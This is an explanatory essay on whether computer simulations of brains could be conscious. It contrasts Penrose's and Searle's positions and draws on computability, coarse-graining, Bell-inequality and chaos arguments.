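# Non-simulatable properties and consciousness

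## What does it mean to say that consciousness cannot be simulated?

Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists disagree about what would happen if a computer calculated everything that goes on in a conscious brain. Some think the computer would be conscious too, while others think it would produce an accurate description of a conscious brain without feeling anything. Still others think no computer could carry out the calculation, however large it was and however long it ran.

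Intuition does not settle whether a computer simulating a brain would be conscious, because calculating a process sometimes reproduces it and sometimes does not. A weather service's computer can calculate how a storm develops, but it produces no rain. A pocket calculator calculating 7 + 5 really does add, even though it too works by changing electrical states according to rules. If consciousness is like rain, a computer could track a brain perfectly without having any experiences. If it is like addition, a computer doing the same calculation would have those experiences.

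Both examples assume that a computer can do the calculation. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, has denied this for the brain since his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He thinks that no computer can calculate everything a conscious brain does. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could in principle calculate all of it, but that the calculation would still not be conscious. People express either view by saying that consciousness "cannot be simulated". This ambiguity is a problem because an argument for one view may not support the other.

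### Experience, simulation and the real thing

In this debate, "consciousness" means subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, borrow this phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and give as examples the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate. Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, describes the same thing in everyday language as the states of awareness that begin when we wake from a dreamless sleep and continue until we fall asleep again, fall into a coma or die. Dreams count too. These definitions identify consciousness without explaining it. They also separate it from intelligence, so a chess program's ability to beat a grandmaster doesn't settle whether it experiences anything.

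A simulation is a computation whose states someone maps onto the states of another system, and which follows that system's changes over time. In a weather model, for example, a stored number might represent the air pressure over Lisbon at noon. The program updates the number, and the model is good if the result matches a barometer reading there an hour later. A system instantiates a property if it actually has that property. The air over Lisbon instantiates a certain pressure, which the number in the computer only represents.

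Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whether the machine is made of neurons, silicon or anything else. Searle called essentially this view "strong AI". He contrasted it with "weak AI", the more cautious view that computers are useful for simulating the mind, as they are for simulating weather patterns or the flow of money in an economy.

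Campero and colleagues explain that "the right computation" can mean two things. It can mean the right pairing of inputs with outputs, so that anything that gives the right responses qualifies, or it can mean the right procedure for getting from input to output. For example, bubble sort and merge sort put any list into the same order by different steps, and a functionalist could think that consciousness depends on the steps. Functionalism also doesn't settle whether digital computers could be conscious, since a functionalist might hold that the right computation has to be analog.

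### A question that no program answers in every case

The claim that no computer can do something requires a definition of a computer that does not depend on current hardware. The standard one is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has unlimited time and an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head reads one square at a time, may rewrite it, and then moves one square to the left or right. A finite table of rules determines what the head does next.

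Turing machines sound feeble, but they can calculate anything a laptop can. Better hardware is faster, but it does not widen the range of problems that can be solved. Even quantum computers do not extend that range. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose (1996) points out that they perform no noncomputational actions, and he does not think they would by themselves explain what the conscious brain does.

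A function assigns exactly one output to each input. It is computable if a single Turing machine, given any input, eventually stops with the correct output on its tape. A real number or a physical quantity is computable if a machine can calculate it to any required precision. π is computable in this sense, although no machine will ever finish writing out its digits.

Turing showed that some functions with exact definitions are not computable. His argument starts from the fact that some programs stop and others run forever. A review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* in the London Review of Books gives the example of a program called Dopey, which is told to find an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. There is no such number, so Dopey searches forever. A person who knows a little arithmetic can see this at once. The halting problem is to find a general method that determines, for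 every program *p* and input *x*, whether *p* will ever stop when it starts on *x*.

Running *p* can show that it stops, but not that it never will, because even after a billion years it might still stop.

Suppose, though, that somebody has found a method and written it up as a program H. Given *p* and *x*, H always finishes. It prints 1 if *p* stops on *x*, and 0 if *p* runs forever. Now a program is a finite string of symbols, so one program can serve as the input to another, or even to itself. Anyone who has H can therefore write a further program, K, which takes a program *p* as its input and does the following:

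1. K uses H to find out whether *p* stops when its input is *p* itself.
2. If H prints 1, K goes into an endless loop.
3. If H prints 0, K stops.

Suppose K is run with K as its input. If it stops, then H, which is always correct, must have printed 1, but after a 1 K loops forever. If it runs forever, then H must have printed 0, but after a 0 K stops. Both cases lead to a contradiction. Since K is easy to write once H is available, H cannot exist.

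The function that H was meant to compute is still well defined. Every program either stops on a given input or doesn't, so each pair of *p* and *x* has a correct answer, 1 or 0. These answers are neither random nor vague. Penrose stresses this because people often take "noncomputational" to mean "random" or "incomprehensible".

Non-computability is a property of the whole infinite table of answers, meaning that no program can get every case right. Any finite part of the table is computable, because a programmer who somehow had the answers could store them in a list for the machine to look up. This causes a problem for Penrose's argument, discussed below.

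### Rules on paper and laws of nature

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, says that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by rule, with pencil and paper and without any flash of insight. Nobody has strictly proved it, because "calculating by rule" is an everyday notion and the Turing machine is a mathematical one. The main evidence for it is that different attempts to make the everyday notion exact have turned out to be equivalent. Turing proved, in an appendix to his 1936 paper, that his formal definition and Church's cover exactly the same functions. Campero and colleagues add that later approaches, such as John von Neumann's, were also equivalent.

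The physical Church–Turing thesis is the conjecture that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of every physical system to any required precision. It covers systems such as rivers, stars and brains, whether or not they compute anything themselves. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, uses the planets to distinguish having computable behaviour from performing computations. The planets' motion is computable, but they manipulate no symbols and so do not orbit the Sun by virtue of performing computations.

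The Church–Turing thesis does not imply the physical Church–Turing thesis. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Gualtiero Piccinini use the term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the argument that the brain follows exact laws, a Turing machine can calculate whatever follows exact rules, and so a Turing machine can calculate the brain. The argument uses "follows" in two senses. A clerk follows a rule by reading it and carrying out the steps, whereas a physical system follows a law in the much weaker sense that the law describes it correctly. A law can describe a system correctly even if nobody can turn that description into a finite series of steps.

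Penrose uses a toy universe to show that a deterministic world need not be computable. The example relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of telling whether algebraic equations have solutions in whole numbers. The mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this in general. Penrose imagines a universe that evolves according to the answers. For example, it might turn red at the thousandth tick of its clock if the thousandth equation on some list has a solution, and blue if it has none. Its future would be completely fixed, but no computer could predict it in general. Penrose does not suggest that the real laws of physics look like this. In a summary of his first book on the subject, Penrose (1990) says the example shows that "well-defined mathematical" does not imply "computable".

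Searle was a little careless in writing that computers can simulate just about anything we can describe precisely, since the toy universe has a precise description but can't be simulated. A defender of Searle can reply that the real universe probably can be, and the defender may be right. The physical thesis does not follow from the Church–Turing thesis, but that is no evidence that it is false. Penrose finds nothing in existing physical theory that would supply the noncomputational process he wants, so he looks for it in a theory of quantum measurement that nobody has yet developed.

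### Penrose's four positions

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose sorted opinions about computation and consciousness into four, and gave them letters.

Position A, which amounts to computational functionalism, is that all thinking is computation and that awareness arises merely from carrying out the right computations. According to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), Penrose's chosen opponent is Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence who called the brain "just a computer made of meat".

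According to position B, awareness is a feature of the brain's physical action, and a computer can simulate any physical action, but simulation "cannot by itself evoke awareness" (the book, quoted by Maudlin). Searle holds this view.

Position C is Penrose's own. The physical action of the brain evokes awareness, and no computation can even properly simulate that action.

Position D is that awareness cannot be explained in physical, computational or any other scientific terms. A review of the book in the mathematics magazine Plus describes Penrose's list as running from "hard AI" to a viewpoint "based on religious mysticism". The neurobiologist John Eccles, a Nobel laureate, comes close to D. Searle calls him the most famous scientist to doubt that consciousness is part of ordinary biological reality, and reports his belief that God attaches the soul to the foetus at about three weeks.

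| Position | Can a computer simulate the brain's physical action? | Would that simulation be conscious? | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Minsky |
| B | Yes | No | Searle |
| C | No | There could be no such simulation | Penrose |
| D | Left open | Science cannot explain awareness in any case | Eccles, roughly |

Anyone who holds B or C will expect a digital computer to lack consciousness, however good its program is. But Searle, who holds B, and Penrose, who holds C, reject different parts of A. Searle accepts that a computer could calculate what the brain does but denies that this is enough for consciousness, while Penrose denies that a computer could do the calculation.

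B and C differ in what they imply about behaviour. If a computer can simulate everything that happens in a brain, it can also calculate the signals the brain would send to the mouth and hands. If those signals controlled a robot, it would do whatever the person would have done, including argue, make jokes and complain of toothache. Someone who holds B must accept that such a robot is possible in principle and that it might experience nothing. On C, there could be no such robot. Penrose writes, in a passage that Maudlin quotes, that a robot's lack of consciousness "ought ultimately to reveal itself" if the interrogation goes on for long enough.

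Penrose regards this as an advantage of C. He thinks of consciousness as an objective physical attribute, and compares questioning a machine to detect it with an astronomer's attempt to find the mass of a distant star. Lacking a better theory of consciousness, he takes a proper pass in such an interrogation as fairly strong evidence that the machine is conscious, because conversation is how we normally judge that other people are. On B, a pass is much weaker evidence. Penrose calls Searle's position tenable but not very helpful, since it gives us no idea why brains have experiences and electronic computers do not, when both carry out algorithms. This seems a fair criticism of B as an explanation, but it does not show that B is false, and nothing in the definition of consciousness guarantees that experience must be detectable through conversation.

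Maudlin raises a difficulty specific to C. A human being can understand only questions of limited length, and only a limited number of them in a lifetime. Even if a question could take 100 millennia to pronounce, as Maudlin allows, the number of possible interrogations would be finite. A computer could therefore in principle hold a table with a suitable answer to every one, worded exactly as Penrose would have worded it. Nobody could build such a table, because the number of possible conversations is far too large, but Penrose's claim is about what is possible in principle, and in principle the table is enough. Similarly, any finite list of answers to the halting problem is computable.

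So a computer could reproduce the outward behaviour of a conscious person over any finite stretch. That leaves C with the claim that the brain's physical action is not computable even if its output is. Maudlin agrees that this combination makes sense. He imagines a super-mathematician who checks whether every natural number is the sum of four squares by going through all of them. No Turing machine can finish that task, but one can print the super-mathematician's answer, which is "yes". Maudlin objects that Penrose has no separate argument for the claim about the brain's physical action. In his view, only behaviour could connect Penrose's logic with physics, since physics has to account for how bodies move, and the claim that behaviour is not computable fails.

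Penrose's own statements support both readings. Maudlin finds a passage in *Shadows of the Mind* where Penrose denies that he is trying to rule out an effective simulation of a mathematician's output, since a computer might get everything right by chance, however improbably. Yet in his reply to Maudlin and eight other critics, Penrose (1996) still maintains that computation could not explain even "the behaviour of a conscious brain". Perhaps he means to stress "explain". A table of ready-made answers would not explain how anyone arrived at them, and Penrose says that his central concern is how we know which mathematical statements are true. He argues from Gödel's theorem that computation cannot account for this knowledge. If his claim is about explanation in this sense, then C is a claim about how brains reach their answers, and no test of finite length could be sure to expose a machine that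 reached the same answers in some other way.

### Soulstuff

"Soulstuff" is an informal, slightly mocking label for a supposed ingredient that brains have and programs lack. It covers many different ideas. Eccles's God-given soul is the obvious case, but the ingredient need not be supernatural. A review of Penrose's 1989 book in The New York Review of Books describes the opinion that the brain is a digital computer and is conscious only because it is made of living material. In an online comment, *I don’t believe any of the various purely computational definitions of personhood*, the commenter tries out a theory that the conscious things are quantum vortices. The commenter allows that a vortex outside a biological brain could be conscious, but a program that simulates a vortex would not be, because it is not a vortex.

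On the vortex theory, the special ingredient could be entirely calculable. A computer might predict every movement of the vortex and still lack what matters, just as the weather computer lacks rain. That kind of soulstuff suits position B. The label "soulstuff" fits Penrose badly, both because he proposes a physical process that no computer can predict and because he says consciousness is within physics, though beyond the physics we know now. In his view, the process also occurs outside brains and usually plays a totally insignificant role.

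Searle calls Penrose a dualist because Penrose believes in a mental world "grounded" in the physical one, and in a third world of mathematical objects. Penrose, however, described himself to Nautilus as "a very materialistic and physicalist kind of person". His view of artificial minds partly supports this description. He allows that a device could be conscious if it harnessed the same noncomputational physics as the brain, though he adds that we are at present totally unable to construct one, even in principle, and that he would rather not call it a machine.

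## Which properties does a simulation share with the thing it simulates?

One of Searle's arguments for position B compares simulated minds with simulations of other things. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he pointed out that nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down or a simulated rainstorm to leave everyone drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he added that nobody can run a car on a simulation of burning petrol, and that a program that simulates digestion will not digest a pizza. Reichert's *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument* quotes a later version, in which Searle says that people who take a computational model of consciousness to be conscious make the same mistake as someone who expects a model of rainstorms in London to get us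 wet.

In Searle's view, adding detail to a simulation would not give it the property being simulated. Certain kinds of thirst arise when angiotensin II, a small protein fragment, makes neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Searle allows that a computer could simulate this accurately down to the last synapse, but he thinks the computer would still not be thirsty, just as a perfect simulation of a stomach would not digest anything.

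The examples rest on the principle that brain processes cause mental states, so anything else that causes mental states must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. Searle compares this to replacing a car's petrol engine with an electric one, which needs at least the same power output to drive the car as fast. A program does not supply such powers, because the same program can run on silicon chips or on old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills. The program's symbols, as symbols, can only bring about its next step.

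This leaves room for artificial minds. Searle thinks that a silicon device might have the right powers, but it would have them because of its physics. He remarks that his own computers hum and give off heat, and that it is logically possible that they also give off consciousness, though he considers this scientifically out of the question. Even if they did, this would not support computational functionalism, which holds that the physical features of the hardware don't matter.

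### A simulated calculator adds

Some simulations share the relevant property with the thing they simulate. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) imagine a program that simulates the logic gates of a desktop calculator. When a user enters 2 + 2, the program shows 4. It has really added the numbers, and anyone who needs the sum can use the answer. Chandaria and colleagues contrast a tikka masala, which nobody can eat in digital form, with currency, which is still currency after a bank digitises it.

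Searle would object to this example. He insists that simulation falls short of duplication for thinking about arithmetic as much as for love or angst, and he wrote in 1980 that a computer that prints "4" does not understand that 4 means 4. Even if he is right, the original calculator never had that understanding either, and the simulated one does everything else that matters for adding. The example therefore refutes the claim that a simulation never has the property it simulates, but it leaves open whether a simulation of understanding or experience would have that property too.

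Currency is a less clear-cut example than addition. Money does not need metal or paper, and a balance in a bank's database is money because people accept it as payment. If somebody copied the bank's software onto a laptop and updated every balance correctly, nobody would be any richer, because people would not accept the copied balances as payment.

### What coarse-graining keeps

Chandaria and colleagues use coarse-graining to explain the difference between storms and calculators. Coarse-graining means describing a system in less detail by treating many detailed states as one. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore where each molecule is. Programmers do the same when they simulate a hurricane, keeping its mathematical relationships and leaving out the water.

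The idea can be put in symbols. Let S be the set of detailed physical states of every system that could carry some pattern, including the original system and any computer that simulates it. Let A be a smaller set of coarse states. The map g takes each detailed state s in S to one coarse state g(s) in A, and many different detailed states can go to the same coarse state. Now take any property P. A simulation keeps P exactly when, for all detailed states s and s′:

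if g(s) = g(s′), then P(s) = P(s′).

In other words, two systems in the same coarse state never differ in P. In this case, philosophers say that P supervenes on the coarse states. A single pair of systems that share a coarse state but differ in P shows that the simulation does not guarantee P.

A traffic light is a small example. Its coarse states are red, green and amber, and it cycles through them in that order. Suppose the red lamp is on one wet winter morning, when the light weighs 20.1 kg including rainwater, and again on a dry summer afternoon, when the light is warmer and weighs 20 kg. A laptop simulates the light by storing a number n, which is 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for amber. At each step the program adds 1 to n, except that it goes from 2 back to 0. The map g takes each of these detailed states to "red": the light on the winter morning, the light on the summer afternoon,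 and the laptop when n is 0.

| | Light in winter | Light in summer | Laptop with n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse state | Red | Red | Red |
| Next coarse state | Green | Green | Green |
| Can it also be in the green state now? | No | No | No |
| Coarse state after 100 steps | Green | Green | Green |
| Mass | 20.1 kg | 20 kg | 1.5 kg |
| Temperature | 2 °C | 35 °C | 45 °C |
| Wet? | Yes | No | No |
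| Does it shine red light on the road? | Yes | Yes | No |

The simulation keeps the properties in the first four rows: the order of the states, the logical relation between red and green, and the arithmetic that gives the state after 100 steps (99 steps make 33 full cycles, and the last step goes from red to green). It loses the mass, heat, wetness and emitted light. A 20 kg computer could run the same program, but the match in mass would be a coincidence.

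This works only if the coarse states determine what happens next. Suppose the light's switch sticks whenever the temperature falls below zero. Then "red" no longer determines whether green follows, and the three-state program will sometimes be wrong. The programmer has to keep more detail, for example by adding a number T for the temperature.

The laptop can store T = 2 while its own temperature is 45 °C, so adding T does not give it the light's temperature. The laptop and the light then share the coarse state "red, 2 °C" but differ in temperature, so the simulation still loses temperature by the criterion. S therefore has to include the computer's states. If S contained only the light's states, temperature would count as kept as soon as somebody stored a number for it, and a good weather model would count as having air pressure.

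Which properties a simulation shares with its target also depends on what the programmer chose to copy. Chandaria and colleagues use g for the map from a system's physical details to the procedure it follows, and h for the map from that procedure to its pairing of inputs with outputs. For instance, g maps bubble sort and merge sort to different procedures, but h maps both to the same input-output pairing. If consciousness depends on the procedure, a program that copies only a brain's outputs could lack it while a program that copies the steps has it.

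### Speed, origin and simulated rain

Temporal properties are harder to classify, because the traffic-light program keeps the order of the states but not how long they last. A red phase that lasts 30 seconds on the street might take a microsecond on the laptop, or a week if somebody works through the program with pencil and paper. Beisbart (2014), in *Are We Sims?*, shows in general that the map from a computer's states to those of its target preserves the order of the states. This order is enough for prediction, since a forecast for Tuesday is useful as long as it arrives before Tuesday.

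Engineers can give a simulation the speed of the thing it simulates, but not its wetness. If the laptop controls a real junction and its clock holds n at 0 for 30 seconds, the red phase actually lasts 30 seconds. But that duration comes from the machine and its clock, and another machine could run the same steps more slowly. If the order of the steps is enough for consciousness, a brain simulation that advances one step a week could be conscious. Someone who thinks experience needs events to happen within fractions of a second can deny this without believing that the events need neurons.

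Historical origin is harder to copy than speed. Suppose a traffic light was the first in its city. An atom-for-atom replica would have the same mass and shine the same red, but it would not have been the first. Two objects in the same detailed state can have different histories, so no mapping based only on present states could preserve this property, whether or not it involves a computer.

David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends computational functionalism, makes a similar exception for knowledge in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993). A system that knows it is raining loses that knowledge if it moves somewhere dry, even if nothing inside it has changed. The money in the bank's database similarly depends on its surroundings. Consciousness might conceivably depend on history or surroundings too, but Searle cannot easily use this against simulations,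 because he holds that anyone who exactly duplicated the causes in the brain could duplicate their effects.

Harnad (2012) says in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* that a simulated furnace cannot heat a real house, only a simulated one. Similarly, simulated rain could soak a simulated coat. If the program also simulates the wearer's skin and brain, the rain will change the simulated nerve signals, and the simulated person will look for shelter and complain about the weather.

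This simulation preserves the chain of events from rain to complaint but contains no physical water. Whether it also preserves the feeling of being wet depends on whether the simulated person feels anything. Reichert notes that the answer depends on whether one accepts computational functionalism, and perhaps on whether "wet" means an experience or a physical property. So we cannot determine from the simulated person's complaints whether simulations are conscious.

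### Two computers that cannot match two particles

The properties missing from the simulations so far involve a particular material, such as water, or a particular time or history. Quantum physics gives a different kind of example, in which one computer can exactly calculate a pattern of results that two separated computers cannot produce.

Suppose that Alice and Bob are far apart and each has a device with a switch. In every round each of them sets the switch to 0 or 1 at random, and each device then shows +1 or −1. Write E₀₁ for the average product of the two results in the rounds where Alice chose 0 and Bob chose 1, and likewise for the other settings. The average is +1 if the results always agree, −1 if they never agree, and 0 if they agree half the time. Physicists combine the four averages into one number, the CHSH value, which takes its name from John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner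 Shimony and Richard Holt:

C = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁.

First let the devices be ordinary computers that cannot exchange messages during a round. Beforehand they may share any programs, instructions and lists of random numbers. In each round this shared data determines what Alice's computer would show for either setting, A₀ or A₁, and what Bob's would show, B₀ or B₁. All four numbers are +1 or −1, and the contribution of one round is

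A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁ = A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).

If B₀ and B₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. The total is therefore always +2 or −2, so its average over many rounds cannot exceed 2. *Single-copy activation of Bell nonlocality via broadcasting of quantum states* (2020) derives this limit in the same way. Alice and Bob see only one of the four products in each round, but because they choose their settings at random, the same limit applies to the total of their measured averages over many rounds. They can reach 2 by having both computers always show +1, since 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

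Now replace the computers with two entangled particles, which are particles that quantum mechanics can describe only with a joint state. *Statistical link between Bell nonlocality and uncertainty relations* (2023) gives a state and measurements that reach the quantum maximum. The state is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Bob chooses between two measurements, σ_z and σ_x, and Alice between the mixtures (σ_z + σ_x)/√2 and (σ_z − σ_x)/√2. For this state, σ_z on both sides gives an average product of 1, and so does σ_x on both sides, while σ_z on one side with σ_x on the other gives 0. The four averages are therefore

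E₀₀ = E₀₁ = E₁₀ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and E₁₁ = −1/√2 ≈ −0.707.

So C = 4/√2 = 2√2 ≈ 2.83. This means the results agree in about 85% of rounds for three of the pairs of settings, and in about 15% when both switches are at 1.

A single computer has no trouble with any of this. It can calculate 2√2 to as many decimal places as anyone wants, and it can also print a convincing table of results:

1. It picks both settings at random.
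2. It picks Alice's result at random.
3. It makes Bob's result the same as Alice's with a probability of about 85%, or about 15% if both settings are 1.

The program works because step 3 uses both settings. If Alice and Bob run it on separate computers, Bob's computer doesn't have Alice's setting and cannot carry out step 3. *Gull's theorem revisited* (2020) discusses this arrangement, in which each computer receives only its own setting. Suppose a round counts as a success if the results agree, unless both settings are 1, in which case it counts as a success if they disagree. On average, the two computers can succeed in at most three-quarters of the rounds, while the particles succeed in about 85%. The computers could match that rate if Alice's setting were sent to Bob's computer, but the particles reach it without any such message.

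Faster computers would not help, because the limit applies to everything that classical physics allows. *Exploring Inequality Violations by Classical Hidden Variables Numerically* (2013) points out that a set of separated computers is itself a classical physical system, not merely a simulation of one. If such a system exceeded the limit of 2, that would be a discovery in physics. Separation matters for quantum devices too. *On-Premises Superconducting Quantum Computer for Education and Research* (2024) describes a CHSH test on two quantum bits inside one quantum computer. The result exceeded the classical limit, but the bits were too close together to rule out an ordinary signal between them.

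A simulation can therefore calculate a physical property without reproducing it. A simulation on one computer keeps the table of probabilities, but it loses the ability to produce results with those probabilities in two places with no message between them. Different kinds of particles can show this ability, so it doesn't depend on one special material, and it concerns only measurement settings and results. So a simulation can lack even a property that seems to be about information.

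None of this suggests that consciousness depends on entanglement. The two cases also differ in that Alice and Bob can compare their records to discover that their computers have failed. If position B is right, no record of a brain simulation's behaviour would show that experience was missing.

### Organisational invariants

Chalmers thinks that a simulation keeps the properties he calls organisational invariants. A system's causal topology is the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. A property is an organisational invariant if every change that preserves this pattern also preserves the property. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, replacing a neuron with a chip that responds to the same inputs in the same way, and replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one.

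Most properties can be lost even when a system's parts still affect each other in the same way, so they are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground is no longer flying, and a stomach rebuilt with metal parts would no longer digest food. Chalmers adds that a tube of toothpaste stops being one if the toothpaste is replaced with peanut butter. He agrees with Searle that a computer model of a hurricane is not a hurricane, because wind and air are part of what "hurricane" means. But he sees no such obvious obstacle for minds. If a simulation shares a brain's causal topology, he says, it actually has all the brain's organisational invariants.

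This is the coarse-graining criterion with causal topology as the preserved property, but Chalmers requires a much more detailed description than the one in the traffic light example, where one number represents the whole system. For a brain, the description must divide it into parts, give each part its own states, and specify how each part's next state depends on the others. A simulation must have parts that affect each other in the same pattern, including in situations that never occur.

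Beisbart doubts that an ordinary computer meets this demand when it simulates a brain. His example is a program that simulates many particles attracting one another. In the model, each particle's position depends on where all the other particles were a moment before. In the hardware, the number for this position changes because of the states of a few registers (small memory cells) and of other parts of the machine that hold the program. Nothing in the simulated system corresponds to those other parts. The same variable may also occupy different places in memory at different times. So the computer goes through its overall states in the right order, but its parts don't interact as the particles do.

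Beisbart concludes that an accurate brain simulation on a general-purpose computer gives us little reason to expect consciousness, even if consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of. His conclusion does not cover special hardware whose electronic parts are connected like neurons, which would resemble a brain much more closely. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks that even a demon moving slips of paper, with one symbol for every neuron, would preserve the brain's causal organisation, because the slips would affect one another through the demon. The two disagree about which intermediate steps can connect one part to another, and so about what counts as the same pattern.

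If a computer does share the brain's causal topology, it would have learning and perception, if Chalmers is right that these states are defined by their causal roles. He does not claim that experience can be defined this way, so he argues for it with a thought experiment. He imagines a person with a neural circuit, an equivalent silicon circuit, and a switch between them. If material made a difference to experience, flipping the switch might turn a red experience into a blue one. But the pattern of interaction would be the same, so the person could not notice or report the change. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that experience is an organisational invariant.

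Harnad replies that if feeling depends on physical dynamics, we should expect a change that nobody can report. Chalmers has stipulated that the two circuits have the same inputs and outputs, so the person cannot act on the difference. The disagreement is over whether this makes an unnoticed change absurd or merely undetectable, and the hurricane example does not help resolve it.

### What the storm and the calculator assume

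The criterion is easy to apply to mass and addition. The light and the laptop share the coarse state "red", but scales show that their masses differ. For addition, anyone can check the sum. Now let s be the state of a brain in pain, s′ the state of a computer that simulates it perfectly, and P the property of feeling pain. The simulation keeps P only if the computer feels pain too. Searle and the functionalists disagree about whether it does, and we have no instrument that measures pain as scales measure mass.

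Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's comparison doesn't settle whether a simulated brain would be conscious. If consciousness depends on biochemistry, the brain is like the hurricane, and a simulation without the chemistry lacks consciousness. If it depends only on how the brain processes information, the brain is like the calculator, and a simulation that reproduces the processing also reproduces consciousness. Arguing from either example alone therefore assumes an answer to what consciousness depends on.

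Reichert finds two arguments mixed together in discussions of simulated storms. The first is that simulated consciousness isn't consciousness. This is true by definition if "simulated" means "fake", but no functionalist claims that fake consciousness is real. The second is that a simulated brain isn't a brain, and therefore isn't conscious. The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if consciousness requires a brain or something physically very like one.

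The simulated storm example still refutes one bad argument, that a computer must be conscious because it accurately simulates a conscious brain. Harnad goes further and thinks that minds are no exception to what is true of other simulated things. Nobody believes that a simulated planet moves or that a simulated heart pumps blood, he says, because we can see that they don't. A synthetic heart does pump blood, because it has the relevant physical powers. Feeling is invisible to everyone except the one who feels it, and Harnad thinks this is the only reason people can imagine that simulated minds are different.

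He may be right about why such a mistake would be easy to make. But if feeling is invisible from outside, its presence in a computer would be as hard to detect as its absence. Planets and hearts are also not a fair sample of the things brains can be compared with. Brains move almost nothing by themselves, and much of what they do, such as remembering and recognising, resembles what a calculator does at least as much as what a heart does. But this resemblance doesn't show that feeling is like calculation too.

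Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify something relevant to consciousness that the simulation lacks. They allow that this might be brain chemistry, electromagnetic fields, quantum processes or metabolism, and they don't claim that present computers have everything needed for consciousness. They do claim that if consciousness depends only on causal and computational organisation, any system that really has this organisation is conscious, whether or not somebody calls it a simulation. They add that the organisation must belong to the machine itself and not only to an observer's description of it.

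It seems reasonable to ask the critic for this missing ingredient, although the functionalist must also say which organisation is enough. Searle's answer is the brain's causal powers. He can point out that angiotensin causes thirst in us. A functionalist agrees, but asks whether anything else with the same role would also cause it, and Searle leaves that question to future research. Penrose objects earlier, at the choice of the map g. If position C is right, no map g can keep everything relevant to consciousness and still leave coarse states whose changes a computer can calculate. That would require a brain process that no Turing machine can simulate.

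## Does physics contain anything that no computer can calculate?

Position C can be true only if the physical Church–Turing thesis is false. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir point out that people use this name for claims of very different strength. A modest version covers only machines that compute. The bold version, which was defined earlier and which position C has to deny, covers every finite physical system. A super-bold version adds every yes-or-no question about a system, such as whether the solar system will stay stable forever. Copeland and Shagrir regard all of them as open empirical hypotheses, so a proof for or against C is too much to expect. But physics offers several candidates for an uncomputable process, and we can assess how much each would help C.

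### Quantities with endless digits

Voltages, distances and concentrations seem to vary continuously, and almost none of the values on a continuous scale are computable. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so an infinite list can contain them all. Each program calculates at most one number, so the list also gives an order to the computable numbers between 0 and 1. If we cover the first of these numbers with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on, the intervals have a total length of at most ε. Since ε can be any positive number, the computable numbers have a total length of zero, and a point picked at random between 0 and 1 is uncomputable with probability 1.

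The halting problem gives an example of something no computer can calculate. Number all the pairs of a program and an input. Let h be the number between 0 and 1 whose *k*th binary digit is 1 if pair *k* eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. A machine that could calculate h to any precision could solve the halting problem by reading off these digits, so no such machine exists.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has argued from this that most physical processes are uncomputable, because they turn one uncomputable quantity into another. Copeland and Shagrir accept this for exact values but think it makes the thesis uninteresting, because approximation is all the thesis asks for. Adding two voltages is a simple case. To get the sum to within 0.001, a machine needs each voltage to within 0.0005, and it doesn't matter whether the remaining digits are computable. On the definition they use,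 a function of real numbers is computable if it meets two conditions:

1. It turns every computable sequence of numbers into another computable sequence.
2. A computable rule gives the input precision needed for any required output precision.

They say the known laws of physics mostly give functions that meet both conditions. A machine still cannot produce the digits of an uncomputable starting voltage by itself, but somebody can give it the first twenty, which is enough unless the twenty-first makes a noticeable difference.

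### Chaos and the forty-sixth digit

In a chaotic system it soon does. Two almost identical starting states lead to very different results, because a small initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast neighbouring states separate. Suppose λ is 1 per second, so that errors grow by a factor of about 2.72 every second. Someone wants to predict a quantity between 0 and 1 after 100 seconds, with an error of at most 0.01. The starting error can then be no larger than

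δ₀ = 0.01 × e^(−100) ≈ 3.7 × 10^(−46),

so the calculation has to start from 46 correct decimal places. A prediction for an hour ahead would need 1,566.

A laptop can easily store 1,566 digits. It also has to carry extra digits through every step, because rounding errors grow just as starting errors do. But the number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the time simulated, and a programmer who knows λ can calculate that number in advance. Chaos therefore means the calculation needs more computing power, but a computer can still do it.

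Chaos does prevent prediction from measurements. If the quantity were a length in metres, no instrument could measure its 46th decimal place. That digit would correspond to a distance about a hundred billion times shorter than the Planck length, at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down.

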